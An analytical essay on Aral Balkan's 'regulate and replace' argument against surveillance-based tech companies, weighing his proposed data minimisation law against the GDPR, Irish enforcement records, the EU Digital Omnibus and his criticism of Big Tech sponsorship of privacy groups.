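# Aral Balkan on regulation, the EU and public funding of alternatives to Big Tech

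## Aral Balkan and his case against Big Tech

Aral Balkan is a designer, programmer and campaigner who runs the Small Technology Foundation, a two-person not-for-profit in Bray, Ireland, with Laura Kalbag, who wrote a book on accessibility. They began in Brighton in 2014 under the name Ind.ie and decided to leave the UK the following year, after the Conservatives won an election on promises of a new surveillance law, a referendum on EU membership and the end of the Human Rights Act. They moved to Sweden in 2016 and to Ireland in 2018, and launched the foundation in 2019. They also released Better Blocker, which blocks trackers on websites, and Site.js, a tool for running a personal site. Balkan now works on what he calls the Small Web, chiefly on Kitten, a development kit, and Domain, a hosting system. They have been short of money. In *Introducing Small Technology Foundation, Site.js, and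 Tincan*, Balkan wrote that his family had used three homes to fund the first five years of work. Kalbag has since taken contract jobs to support them both.

Balkan opposes companies that make their money from personal data, above all Google and Facebook (whose parent company is now Meta). He wants governments to "regulate and replace" them, by restricting them in law and funding a different kind of technology to take their place. He directs the demand for funding mainly at the EU. Most of the essays that make this case date from 2017 to 2020. They are polemics that rely heavily on imagery, such as factory farms, spiders and tumours, but their reasoning is fairly orderly.

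### People farming and the extended self

Balkan objects to a business model he calls "people farming", in which a company tracks what people do, builds a profile of each person, and uses it to influence that person for profit. *In 2020 and beyond, the battle to save personhood and democracy* contrasts printed newspapers, which did not track their readers, with the Guardian's website, which lets more than two dozen other companies track its visitors. Balkan says, without giving a source, that Google can see activity on 70 to 80% of the web. He adds that such companies also buy from data brokers and learn about card payments in ordinary shops.

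He calls the resulting profile a simulation of a person. *Slavery 2.0 and how to avoid it*, his May 2019 essay for the magazine of the German Federal Cultural Foundation, describes an imaginary corporation that runs tests on these simulations all day to learn, for example, what a woman fears and what she will do that afternoon. The corporation uses the answers to sell her a dress or win her vote. Balkan then tells his readers that they already live in this world. He offers no evidence of how well the manipulation works, but the companies have a reason to collect the data either way, because advertisers pay for the attempt.

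Offscreen's *Aral Balkan*, a magazine profile from his years in Malmö, introduces him as a self-proclaimed "cyborg rights activist". The idea behind that title is central to his moral case. By a cyborg he means anyone who extends their biological abilities with technology, including a cave dweller with a spear, Galileo with his telescope and everyone with a smartphone. Unlike the rest of us, Galileo used his technology without anyone else seeing what he was looking at. Balkan writes that if Galileo had bought his telescope from Facebook, the company would have recorded all of it.

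Balkan argues that people now keep parts of their minds on phones and distant servers, so the self no longer ends at the skin. Since human rights law exists to protect the integrity of the self, he reasons, it must protect this "extended self" too. In his view, a company that owns the digital parts of a person partly owns the person, which is why the title refers to slavery. He opposes a separate list of "digital rights" because he expects they would be lesser rights, so he wrote his Universal Declaration of Cyborg Rights as an addendum to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

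In *The Three Laws of Personal Devices*, Balkan (2021) turned the idea into proposed legislation. A device would have to work only in its owner's interests. Any feature that can keep its data and algorithms on the owner's device would have to do so; where that is impossible, the data would have to be end-to-end encrypted, with the owner holding the only key. This second law resembles the General Data Minimisation Regulation he proposed in 2018. Under the third, all hardware, software and services would have to be free and open. The protection covers only data about people. In the essay reproduced in P2P Foundation's *On the Necessity of Protecting our Extended Cyborg Self*, he says data about the world, or "data about rocks", should belong to everyone in common.

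Balkan's argument is weakest where it moves from using a device to being partly made of it. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) treats it as a real question whether phones and laptops are proper parts of a person or merely valuable peripherals, and the answer may affect how the law should protect them. A profile is a harder case than a phone. A diary in a Google document arguably belongs to the self, because its author wrote it and thinks with it. A company's guess that the author is in debt is somebody else's inference, and it may be false. Balkan himself warns that a profile could mark an innocent person as a terrorist. Calling such a guess part of the self stretches the idea a long way, and the comparison with slavery stretches it further. Little in his political programme depends on this claim, though, and someone who thinks a profile is just a powerful file in the wrong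 hands can accept everything that follows.

Balkan calls the wider economic system surveillance capitalism, a term he borrows from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who uses it for making money from data about people's behaviour. He quotes Zuboff as calling it "a rogue mutation of capitalism", which he takes to imply that capitalism is otherwise fine. Balkan sees it instead as a natural development of capitalism, driven by a feedback loop in which companies invest their wealth in surveillance, use the insight it gives them into people's lives to change what people do, and gain more wealth to invest.

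Balkan's reading of Zuboff is a little uncharitable, since calling surveillance capitalism a mutation doesn't imply that the rest of capitalism is healthy. If it is a mutation, though, a good enough law might remove it and leave ordinary companies in place. That won't be enough if Balkan is right, because investors seeking growth will keep returning to surveillance, and the law will need help from organisations they cannot buy.

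### Small Tech and the stayup

Balkan uses the term Small Tech for what those organisations would make, "everyday tools for everyday people" meant to serve human welfare, not corporate profit. The Small Technology Foundation defines Small Tech by ten principles concerning privacy, ownership and access.

There are three privacy principles. *Private by default* means that people's data stays with them until they choose to share it. *Peer to peer* means that their devices connect directly, without a company's server in control. *Zero knowledge* means that those who make or host a tool cannot read the data, either because it never reaches them or because they lack the key.

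Four of Small Tech's principles concern ownership. Small Tech is *personal*, serving individuals and not startups or enterprises, and *non-commercial*, built by not-for-profit organisations. It is *interoperable*, so different tools can exchange data through common protocols. It is also *share alike*, with a copyleft licence that requires anyone who builds on the software to release their improvements on the same terms. The last two principles depend on each other. With interoperability alone, a rich company could adopt a common protocol, add features and lock people in. The licence stops the company from keeping those additions to itself.

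Three of the principles concern access: *easy to use*, *inclusive* and *non-colonial*. *Non-colonial* means that a team building for a particular group should resemble that group or, failing that, the group should be able to adapt the tool for itself.

The Small Web applies all this to websites. (The term has other uses; *An other Small Web definition* (smolweb, 2023), on a site that promotes lighter web pages, notes that Balkan's is different.) In Balkan's version, described in *What is the Small Web?* (2020), each server hosts one application for one person. Companies such as Facebook save money by putting thousands of people on each machine. A network of one-person servers has no such economies of scale, which Balkan considers an advantage because no company grows as the network grows. The hard part is making a personal server as easy to get as a social media account, with no technical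 knowledge required. Balkan admitted that he was "not there yet", and the foundation still lists Kitten and Domain as work in progress.

Balkan thinks *stayups* should build these tools. In *Small Technology*, he explains the term through ownership. A company with equity capital has owners who can sell it. Once the founders of a startup take venture capital, they have in effect already sold it, because the investors get their return from an exit, meaning a sale to a larger company or a stock-market listing. A stayup has no equity capital. In Ireland and the UK it can be a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares, so Google or any other company it set out to replace cannot buy it. It may charge for hosting, sell apps, accept donations and apply for grants, and it may still fail.

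### The argument in five premises

"Regulate and replace" appears as a programme in a post about his plans for 2019. There Balkan, in *Baby steps*, promised to go on attacking the good reputation of Google and Facebook, to keep blocking their trackers with Better Blocker, and to build prototypes of an alternative. Put together with the other essays, the case runs like this:

1. Companies that live on people farming cannot be reformed, because their income depends on surveillance.
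2. Regulation can limit the harm they do, but it builds nothing to replace them.
3. Venture capital will not fund the replacement.
4. Public money therefore has to.
5. Politicians will neither regulate effectively nor pay for alternatives while these companies pass for good actors, and respectable partners and sponsorship help them to pass.

Balkan gives two reasons for the third premise. Investors will not pay to destroy a lucrative business model that they helped to create, and they need very high returns from the few startups that succeed. In his example, a venture capitalist puts $5 million into each of ten startups and expects nine to fail. To get back five to ten times the total $50 million, the investor needs $250 million to $500 million from the survivor, which must therefore be worth something like a billion dollars. The only technology business model Balkan knows of that grows so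 fast is people farming. He likes to say that 99.99999% of investment goes into surveillance-based companies, which is best read as "nearly all" rather than as a literal figure.

Balkan wants governments to fund many small, independent not-for-profits that would build and run the alternatives themselves. He does not want public ownership, because "the only thing worse than a corporate panopticon is a state one". The fifth premise explains why none of this has happened and why he puts so much effort into reputations.

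Much of Balkan's argument depends on his first premise, that Google cannot give up profiling and stay in business. If it could, a strict law might make Google decent, and there would be less need for taxpayers to fund its replacement.

### Can the companies change?

Balkan made his fullest case for this premise in an argument with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. In March 2017, on the web's 28th birthday, Berners-Lee published a letter warning that people had lost control of their personal data. He proposed working with web companies to give people back a fair level of control. In *We didn’t lose control*, Balkan called the proposal naive. He wrote that the web isn't broken for Google and Facebook, which earn tens of billions a year from it and have no motive to fix it. Two years later he added that the fines they faced barely exceeded a couple of days' revenue. He compares the companies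 to Big Tobacco and argues for limiting the damage by law instead of waiting for them to reform.

But these companies sell advertising, which is much older than profiling. Someone who searches for hiking boots has already told Google what they want, and a shop can bid for a place beside that search without knowing anything else about the person. Such advertising pays well. Figures on the blog of the investor Tomasz Tunguz put Google's search advertisements at $38.40 per thousand views and its display advertisements, the banners on other people's sites, at $3.12. The search figure is about twelve times higher, even though search advertising needs profiles less. Google also earns money directly from customers through its cloud computing business, which grew by 63% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

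These are rough numbers from an investor's blog, and they do not isolate what profiling adds, since Google can also use what it knows about a person to choose search advertisements. Still, they make it hard to believe that Google would collapse without its profiles. Meta is a better example for Balkan. People don't search for products in a feed of friends' photographs, so Meta has to infer what they might buy, and nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. Without profiles, it could match advertisements to nearby posts or charge for access, but it would lose far more than Google would.

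Balkan has answered the point about paid services in two footnotes. In his reply to Berners-Lee, he says that products people pay for will most likely violate their privacy too, unless the design is decentralised or zero knowledge. In his essay on the Small Web, he says that as surveillance companies gain power, they can demand both money and data. This seems right as far as it goes, since earning money from subscriptions doesn't by itself make a company stop earning money from data.

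But the answer changes the premise from "their income depends on surveillance" to "nobody makes them stop". A company that takes both money and data could presumably survive on the money if a law banned it from taking the data.

Neither footnote deals with advertising that uses no profiles. Balkan comes closest in *Small Technology*, where he remarks that these companies want people's attention only because it yields data. A company that sold advertisements without profiles would want attention for its own sake, and would have good reason to keep people scrolling. So Balkan could fairly say that ending profiling would leave much of what he dislikes in place, but he would then have to give up his view that the fuss about attention and addiction distracts from the real problem.

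AI companies raise the same difficulty, because many of them sell subscriptions. Balkan's recent comments on AI are brief posts on the social network Mastodon. According to copies on Elektrine, in April 2026 he proposed calling data centres "data farms", with the public as livestock. A week later, in a post tagged with Meta's name, he joked about people who work at a "factory farm for human beings" and find that it farms them too. Two undated posts give a clearer view of his reasoning. In one, he says that the scariest thing about AI is the corporations that own it and the data that makes it work, and that ethical AI requires taxing billionaires "to extinction" and funding technology from the commons. In the other, he accepts AI that handles personal data only if it is free and open and runs on devices that people own and control. Here he objects to corporate ownership itself. This objection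 would apply even to a company that never sold an advertisement, but it is separate from the first premise and needs its own defence.

The premise that these companies "cannot be reformed" holds only in a weaker form. Google and Meta have strong reasons not to give up profiling voluntarily, and Balkan is right that appealing to their goodwill is a poor plan. The tobacco comparison implies more than this, and that further claim fails, at least for Google. Google without profiles would still have a search engine and advertisers who want to appear on it, whereas a cigarette company without tobacco has nothing to sell. A strict enough law might therefore force the change that Balkan thinks is impossible.

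## Why he thinks data protection law is not enough

Balkan wants strict laws. In *Out of the frying pan and into the fire*, a 2018 essay, he called on governments to limit how much data companies such as Google and Facebook gather, process and keep, to fine them "meaningful amounts", and even to break them up. But he expects these measures only to reduce the harm. Replacing the companies also requires funding for alternatives, which fines do not provide, because "ethical technology does not grow on trees". The alternatives he listed included Mastodon and the computer maker Purism. He wrote that many such projects had little or no funding and that a single personal tragedy could end them.

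Taken literally, this second premise is nearly a truism, since banning something does not create an alternative to it. But a law can give people a reason to build one. *Helping Europe's digital economy take off*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for European Reform, gives the example of green technology, in which early climate laws helped the EU become a leader. Subsidies for wind and solar power also helped, which fits Balkan's case for public funding.

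In November 2019, Balkan spoke at a European Parliament event on internet regulation organised by the Greens and the Pirates. By his own account in *The Future of Internet Regulation at the European Parliament*, he urged the EU to go beyond data protection and legislate for algorithmic transparency and, ultimately, data minimisation. (Algorithmic transparency usually means that outsiders can find out how a system ranks, recommends or decides.) He added that laws to reduce harm must go together with laws that encourage a different way of building technology, and with public funding for it. So he thinks law can help alternatives to Big Tech develop, but not on its own.

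### Break-ups and nationalisation

Balkan would let governments break up Google or Facebook but not nationalise them. He explained why in the 2018 essay, replying to Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. Mazzucato had proposed in *MIT Technology Review* that a public repository own the public's data and sell it to the tech companies. She argued that taxpayers had funded much of the underlying technology, including the internet and Google's search algorithm, while private companies were making the profits.

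Balkan agreed with the complaint but rejected Mazzucato's remedy. A repository can only sell data that someone has collected, and he thinks nobody should have collected this data. Under her scheme, the tracking would continue and the state would receive part of the revenue. Nationalisation would be no better, because the government would then run the surveillance.

Balkan's distinction between data about people and data about the world is easy to apply to data about rocks, but harder to apply to a traffic map, which describes the roads but depends on the movements of drivers' phones. His rule gives data about individuals to those individuals, who could presumably choose to pool it, but he does not explain how that would work. Still, he is right about the repository, because a state that earned money from selling personal data would have a reason to want more of it.

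He does not mention that breaking up a company can leave its business model unchanged. If a government forced Meta to sell Instagram, Instagram would still make its money from advertising and would have just as much reason to profile people. Of the measures he lists, only the limits on data collection directly affect the business model, and he has his own proposal for those limits.

### The GDPR and the GDMR

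The GDPR already limits what data companies can collect. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and companies generally cannot reuse it for an incompatible one. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. Companies must build these principles into their systems, taking account of the risks, the cost and the state of the art, and by default they must process only the data each purpose requires.

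The trouble, from Balkan's side, is that the company chooses the purpose. If it offers to sort people's photographs on its servers, it needs their photographs on its servers. His General Data Minimisation Regulation, which he set out in *GDMR*, would take that choice away. It has two rules:

1. If a company can build a feature so that the data and the algorithms stay entirely on a person's own devices, it must build it that way.
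2. If the service needs a central server so that others can find it, or so that it works while the person's devices are off, the company must end-to-end encrypt any private information it copies there, and only the person may hold the key.

The test under the GDPR is whether a company needs the data for its purpose, while the test under the GDMR would be whether the feature could run on the person's device, whatever the company's purpose. The two tests overlap, because a regulator could argue under the GDPR that a company does not need data on its servers if a phone could do the same job. But Article 25 of the GDPR lets the company argue that this would cost too much, and the GDMR would not.

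Balkan ends the post by promising that if the EU adopted the GDMR today, surveillance capitalism would be dead tomorrow and a European alternative would be born. This is an odd promise, since he thinks that regulation builds nothing. He more or less takes it back in a footnote, where he says that the alternative needs public money and that its builders must be impossible to buy.

The on-device rule could also be awkward for Balkan, because a law that obliges companies to move features onto people's devices does produce new technology, which Google and Apple would be well placed to supply. Balkan would fairly object that they would still own the software, but a voter who cares only about privacy, not ownership, might be quite satisfied.

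### Four test cases

Balkan does not work through any products in detail. The four cases below are not his.

Grouping photographs by face is the easiest case. A recent phone can do this without a server, so under the GDMR a company that does it on a server would have to stop. Somebody with an old, cheap phone might then lose the feature, because the GDMR has no rule about whose device to judge by.

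A messaging app with a backup server fits the encryption rule almost exactly. The server can store messages while the recipient's phone is off, in a form the company cannot read. Some people would lose messages this way, because the company could not recover them for someone who had lost their key. The server also needs a delivery address for each message, and a record of who writes to whom can reveal a great deal. The encryption rule covers "any private information", with no exception for delivery details, so a strict court might find that an ordinary messaging server breaks the law.

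Neither rule covers web search. The on-device rule does not apply because an index of the web is far too large for a phone, so the search has to run on a company's server, which ordinarily has to read the query. Nor does the encryption rule, which covers servers that make a service findable or available, because a search engine needs its server to do the computing. Read literally, the GDMR would let Google read every query and keep it forever. The GDPR is stricter here, because it limits how long Google may keep queries and what else it may do with them. Balkan's later *Three Laws of Personal Devices* would require end-to-end encryption for whatever cannot stay on the device. This closes the gap, but it would seem to make ordinary web search illegal.

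The hardest case is an AI assistant with a small version that runs on a laptop and a much stronger one that needs a data centre. The small version can draft letters and answer questions, so in one sense the company can build the feature on the device and would have to withdraw the strong version. The company would reply that the feature is solving hard problems, which the laptop cannot do. Both descriptions are accurate, and the GDMR has no rule for choosing between them. A service that was legal in January might also become illegal by December because someone had worked out how to shrink the model.

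A company could also obey the GDMR and still farm people by having each phone build its owner's profile and pick the advertisements itself, so that the data never left the device. The two-paragraph version would not forbid this, but the *Three Laws* would, because they require a device to work only in its owner's interests.

Despite these problems, keeping data on people's devices is still a good default, and the GDMR is clearer than the GDPR about photographs and messages. But somebody would have to decide how much slower, more expensive or worse a local version may be before it stops counting as the same feature, and Balkan does not say who. A sensible fix would be to let a company use its servers if it can prove that the local version would be seriously worse, though this would bring back some of the weighing he wanted to avoid.

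The job would probably fall to the national data protection authorities and then to the courts, as it does under the GDPR. Their record with the largest companies is not encouraging.

### Ireland's unpaid fines

Most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator under the GDPR. By its own count, the Commission had issued €4.04 billion in fines between the GDPR taking effect and April 2026. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that companies had paid about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent, of the total. Of the €1.55 billion in fines from 2023, they had paid €815,000.

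The main reason is that under Irish procedure, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026), and if it does, the commission cannot collect anything until the appeal ends.

Investigations are also slow. On 13 November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine for the company behind the dating app Tinder, in an inquiry opened in January 2020. The commission's workload is growing too. It had 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% on the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

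Ireland's regulator has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its €4 billion total is almost four times that of France, which comes second, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. This is less impressive than it sounds, since one would expect the largest fines where the largest companies are, but it is still hard to say that the regulator does nothing.

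Fines may be the wrong thing to count, because an order to stop doing something can hurt a large company much more. The GDPR's maximum fine for such a company is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or roughly two weeks' sales. When the Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 for sending European users' data to China, it also ordered the company to suspend the transfers, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. TikTok appealed.

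In *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, Riekeles and Ryan (2025) think that orders of this kind could do most of what Balkan wants. Georg Riekeles works at the European Policy Centre, a think tank, and Johnny Ryan runs the enforcement unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They rely on the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, under which Meta could not use what people tell it on a social network to strengthen unrelated parts of its business. They write that enforcing this principle alone "would effectively break up every giant US tech firm".

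That is a large claim for an opinion piece, and "break up" is probably too strong. Google could own a search engine, a map service and a video site and keep their data separate, but it would lose the combined profile, which is what Balkan most objects to. If Riekeles and Ryan are right, the EU has never properly enforced its data protection law against the companies that matter most, so the GDPR's disappointing record does not show that such laws are weak.

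Balkan's premise still holds, because even a well-enforced GDPR would not produce any software. Riekeles and Ryan expect European start-ups to grow once enforcement makes room for them. Balkan expects those start-ups to take venture capital and end up owned by Google or a similar company. All three could therefore agree entirely about enforcement and still disagree about whether the public has to fund the alternatives.

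### The cost to small firms

Other critics think the GDPR demands too much, especially of small companies. Diego Sánchez de la Cruz (2025) makes this case in *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, written for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks. Relying on several economic studies, he argues that large firms can afford the lawyers, engineers and data protection officers that compliance requires, while small ones struggle.

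Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half after it took effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share.

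The app figures are striking, but they do not measure what people lost. Some of those apps may have done little except harvest data, and a privacy law is meant to get rid of such apps. Sánchez de la Cruz also cites a 26% fall in European venture capital deals relative to the US, but this would hardly trouble Balkan, who thinks the problem starts with venture capital.

The rise in concentration should trouble him because it means that a law against surveillance helped the two companies he most wants to replace. However, Johnson and colleagues found that the rise had disappeared from the market as a whole by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising suppliers.

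The complaints about weak enforcement and about small firms are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. A small company cannot afford a long court case, so it complies, closes, or moves its business to a supplier that looks safe, while Google can appeal for years. Tougher enforcement against the largest companies or simpler duties for the smallest would narrow this difference, and neither requires a weaker law for Google. CER similarly recommends better enforcement of the EU's digital laws together with targeted changes to the GDPR.

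The GDMR might be better for small developers than the GDPR is. Someone who writes an app that keeps all its data on the user's phone holds no personal data and has little to comply with. Small firms that depend on servers would fare worse, because they would have to redesign their products or prove that they couldn't. Large companies would have the same duty, but they would have far more lawyers to argue about what "can be built".

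### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now moving in roughly the opposite direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the package deregulation. The part that amends the AI Act has already passed, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported in July. The changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

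The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information which could identify someone would not always count. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the existing definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But the Council does want to make AI training easier. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, companies could train AI on personal data without asking for consent if they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object.

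The Council also rejected the one proposal that civil society groups had welcomed, which would have let people refuse tracking once, for example in their browser, and required websites to respect that choice. France and Germany had opposed the proposal, warning of harm to European business. Germany still voted against the Council's final position, along with Austria and Estonia.

The Irish government, which led the negotiations, says the changes will cut compliance costs and help innovation. Robin Berjon, a technologist who supports simplification, is doubtful. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, he finds that a few provisions in the Commission's proposal simplify the law, but more would work against the proposal's own aims.

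The omnibus gives Balkan a better argument for his second premise than the one he made in 2018. Legislators can weaken a privacy law years after passing it, and the companies it restrains will keep asking them to. Free software that people already run on their own machines is much harder to take back.

The changes to the GDPR cannot take effect until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, and Parliament does not yet have a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. In October Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. That may be optimistic, because in December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks over a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

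## His criticism of "ethical" initiatives and Big Tech sponsorship

Balkan argues in his fifth premise that lawmakers go easy on Google and Facebook because the companies still pass for good actors. In his view, anyone respectable who takes their money or shares a stage with them therefore helps to block both regulation and funding for alternatives. In the December 2018 post that introduced "regulate and replace", he promised to keep calling out "the doctors in the cigarette ads in technology". American tobacco companies once used pictures of doctors to make smoking look safe, and he thinks some privacy groups now make Google look safe in the same way.

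The premise combines the claims that sponsorship improves a company's reputation, changes what the recipients say, and changes the law. Balkan argues as though each effect led to the next, but sponsorship could improve a company's reputation without silencing anyone, or silence a few critics without affecting the law.

### The satirical essay of January 2019

In *I was wrong about Google and Facebook*, Balkan pretends to apologise for spending years calling the two companies a threat to privacy and democracy. He writes that he must have been mistaken, because so many admirable organisations work with them. All the praise is ironic until the end, where he tells these organisations to refuse the money and "stop legitimising these bastards".

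Balkan begins with a conference on copyleft, the type of licence that Small Tech requires. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, organised it with sponsorship from Google, Microsoft and the Free Software Foundation. Balkan's claim that Google bans copyleft licences at work is too sweeping, since Android runs on the Linux kernel, which has such a licence. He objects mainly to the three sponsors' logos appearing side by side. A policymaker who finds him melodramatic can point to them, and he asks how he could blame anyone for doing so.

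Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Apple both promise privacy and make Google the default search engine in their browsers. Balkan says that Mozilla takes hundreds of millions of dollars from Google and that Apple's deal brings in $12 billion. People who trust either company could reasonably conclude that Google is safe.

GNOME, a desktop for Linux that Balkan uses himself, had Google on its advisory board. Its email program, Geary, listed Gmail first and made it easier to set up than most other services. Balkan wrote the same support for FastMail, the email service he uses, but the developers rejected it. He thinks they should at least warn people that Google reads their messages to profile them. This is the weakest of his cases, because Google had by then announced that it would stop scanning Gmail to target advertisements, and the developers may have listed Gmail first to save people time,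 since it is so popular.

Facebook gave a keynote at the Nordic Privacy Arena, a yearly meeting of data protection officers, and included a slide on how to make a Facebook ad. By Balkan's account, the organisers told him to be nice to Facebook and Google and not to question Facebook's speaker afterwards, as he had questioned Mozilla's. They also cut his question to Mozilla from the video. If he is right, the organisers both gave Facebook a platform and protected it from a critic.

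The Facebook speaker had previously worked for the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which Balkan calls famous for its revolving doors. The usual worry is that officials will be lenient with a possible future employer. One person's career can't show that the CNIL was lenient, though, and it fined Google €50 million in the same month as the essay.

Balkan's best evidence that sponsorship buys reputation comes from RightsCon, a conference run by the digital rights group Access Now. He quotes its pitch to sponsors, which offers them "exposure, goodwill, and growth". He also lists Amsterdam Privacy Week and two other conferences, CPDP and FOSDEM, without going into detail.

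It is less clear whether the companies benefited from the sponsorship. By 2018 people were calling the public's growing hostility to them the "techlash", and displaying a logo at a privacy conference probably would not reverse it.

### "Ethics" as public relations

Balkan also criticises the ethics work that Big Tech companies fund themselves. In *Ethics as PR (or the ‘Some Very Good People Work There!’ Fallacy)*, from 2021, he notes that DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, sponsors and leads research on the ethics of AI. He then says that Philip Morris has people working on ethics in health and ExxonMobil on ethics in environmentalism, but admits that he made those two up. He argues that everyone would laugh at an environmental ethicist from ExxonMobil, yet policymakers invite Google's ethicists to help draft privacy rules.

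Balkan accepts that many good people work at Big Tech companies, but he thinks this makes things worse, because the more admirable they are, the more legitimacy they bring. In his view, they cannot change a company from inside, since its business model determines what it is. He cites the ethicists whom Google hired and then fired when, as he puts it, they didn't reach the conclusions it wanted.

Those firings support his view that a company tolerates its ethicists only up to a point. But the ethicists had reached their unwelcome conclusions while Google was paying them. Balkan himself calls the result a public relations nightmare for the company, so in-house critics can evidently do some damage.

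*The contestation of tech ethics*, an academic paper, supports part of the charge. It describes companies using ethics to "defuse criticism and government regulation" without committing themselves to behave ethically. It says the real dispute is over what the word covers and who gets to define it, and does not treat ethics as a lost cause. Balkan, by contrast, has more or less given up on the word. He promoted "Small Tech" partly because he wanted a term so contrary to Big Tech's interests that no large company could adopt it.

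In the same essay, he complains that these ethics initiatives focus on "superficial symptoms", namely attention and addiction. He thinks the companies want attention only for the data, so even if people spent less time on a less addictive Facebook, it would still farm them for data.

This criticism fits the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2018 whose most prominent figure, Tristan Harris, is a former Google design ethicist. According to Pocket's *Why Silicon Valley can’t fix itself*, the movement around the Center mainly proposes designing products to be less addictive and manipulative. But Balkan does not name the Center in these essays, and some of its sympathisers enjoyed his satire. In a Humane Tech forum thread named after his essay *I was wrong about Google and Facebook*, a member joked that the forum and the Center could now close.

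The essays also don't mention the Contract for the Web, a set of principles for governments, companies and the public led by Berners-Lee's Web Foundation. Meyer (2018) reported in *Google and Facebook Join Tim Berners-Lee’s ‘Contract for the Web’* that the two companies joined in November 2018. Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also backed it, according to Common Dreams' *Contract for the Web* (2019). *Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web. Can he save it?* (2019), an opinion piece in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, argued that the companies' endorsements were reason enough to dismiss the plan.

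Before the Contract existed, Balkan had made a similar argument about the foundation behind it, the Web Foundation. In his 2017 reply to Berners-Lee, he wrote that nobody could regard the foundation as independent because Google and Facebook both helped to fund it. He thought Berners-Lee was sincere but could not attack the two companies without discrediting organisations he led.

### The Basecamp episode

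Balkan has also endorsed a company and later regretted it. In March 2021 he and Kalbag interviewed David Heinemeier Hansson, co-founder of the software company Basecamp, for their foundation's live video series. Hansson seemed an ideal guest because he had written in 2019 that it was "time for small tech", and Basecamp had grown by charging for its products instead of seeking venture capital. Balkan and Kalbag had just moved their email to Basecamp's service, HEY.

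Five weeks later, Basecamp's owners banned political discussion on the company's internal accounts. Balkan shared Jane Yang's open letter to them, apologised for the interview and wrote that Basecamp was "NOT Small Tech in any way". The interview remains online in Small Technology Foundation's *Small is Beautiful #7* (2021), with his note above it.

Basecamp had never qualified as Small Tech under the foundation's written principles, because it was a for-profit company with owners and its main products were not free and open source. Balkan knew this, and said in the interview that he cared more that it had a sustainable business. He changed his mind because of the owners' conduct, which the ten principles do not cover, and now wrote that "Small Tech is political through and through".

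He deserves credit for correcting himself in public, which is what he asks of others. But the episode makes his criticism of them look a bit harsh. He had judged Basecamp mainly by how it made its money and was wrong about the rest. The foundation's rule against Big Tech sponsorship would not have helped, because Basecamp was neither Big Tech nor a sponsor.

### Does the money change what recipients say?

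Balkan's best argument that sponsorship influences those who receive it concerns universities. He quotes the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, who refuses to take funding from Google. Abebe accepts that a single researcher may be able to keep the money separate from the work, but expects that when many researchers share a funder, the whole field will move towards work that serves that funder. Balkan also quotes Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared the behaviour of Big Tech with that of Big Tobacco and found the parallels worrying. They acknowledge that the most damning evidence about tobacco emerged only after years of litigation.

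Tobacco research also offers a more direct test of industry influence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, against 13% of the others. A resemblance between the two industries' tactics is much weaker evidence. It is a good reason to be suspicious of Google's grants, but it does not show how far they have changed anyone's findings. The effect would also be harder to detect in AI ethics, where studies seldom give yes-or-no answers that can be counted. If Abebe is right, the grants would mostly affect which questions researchers leave unasked.

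Some of the organisations in Balkan's satire have acted against their funders, though they might have gone further without the money. In 2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy urged developers to leave GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, a sponsor of its copyleft conference. Firefox has blocked many third-party tracking cookies by default since 2019, which goes against the interests of an advertising company like Google.

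Mozilla is the hardest case because it depends so heavily on one company. When Balkan wrote on Mastodon that "Mozilla isn't an ally", one person replied that it seemed less bad than the largest technology companies. Balkan answered that it was, if anything, worse, because people believe it is a not-for-profit fighting for human rights. Somebody else then defended Mozilla, saying that nobody can develop a secure browser without paid staff, and that its ownership structure ties it to a mission and not to shareholders. (A non-profit foundation owns the company that makes Firefox.)

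The defence about cost is serious. Mozilla says its foundation received $7.8 million in donations, grants and government funding in 2023. Balkan puts Google's payments at about half a billion dollars a year, more than sixty times as much. His own foundation refuses such money, and its finances show that this can be expensive.

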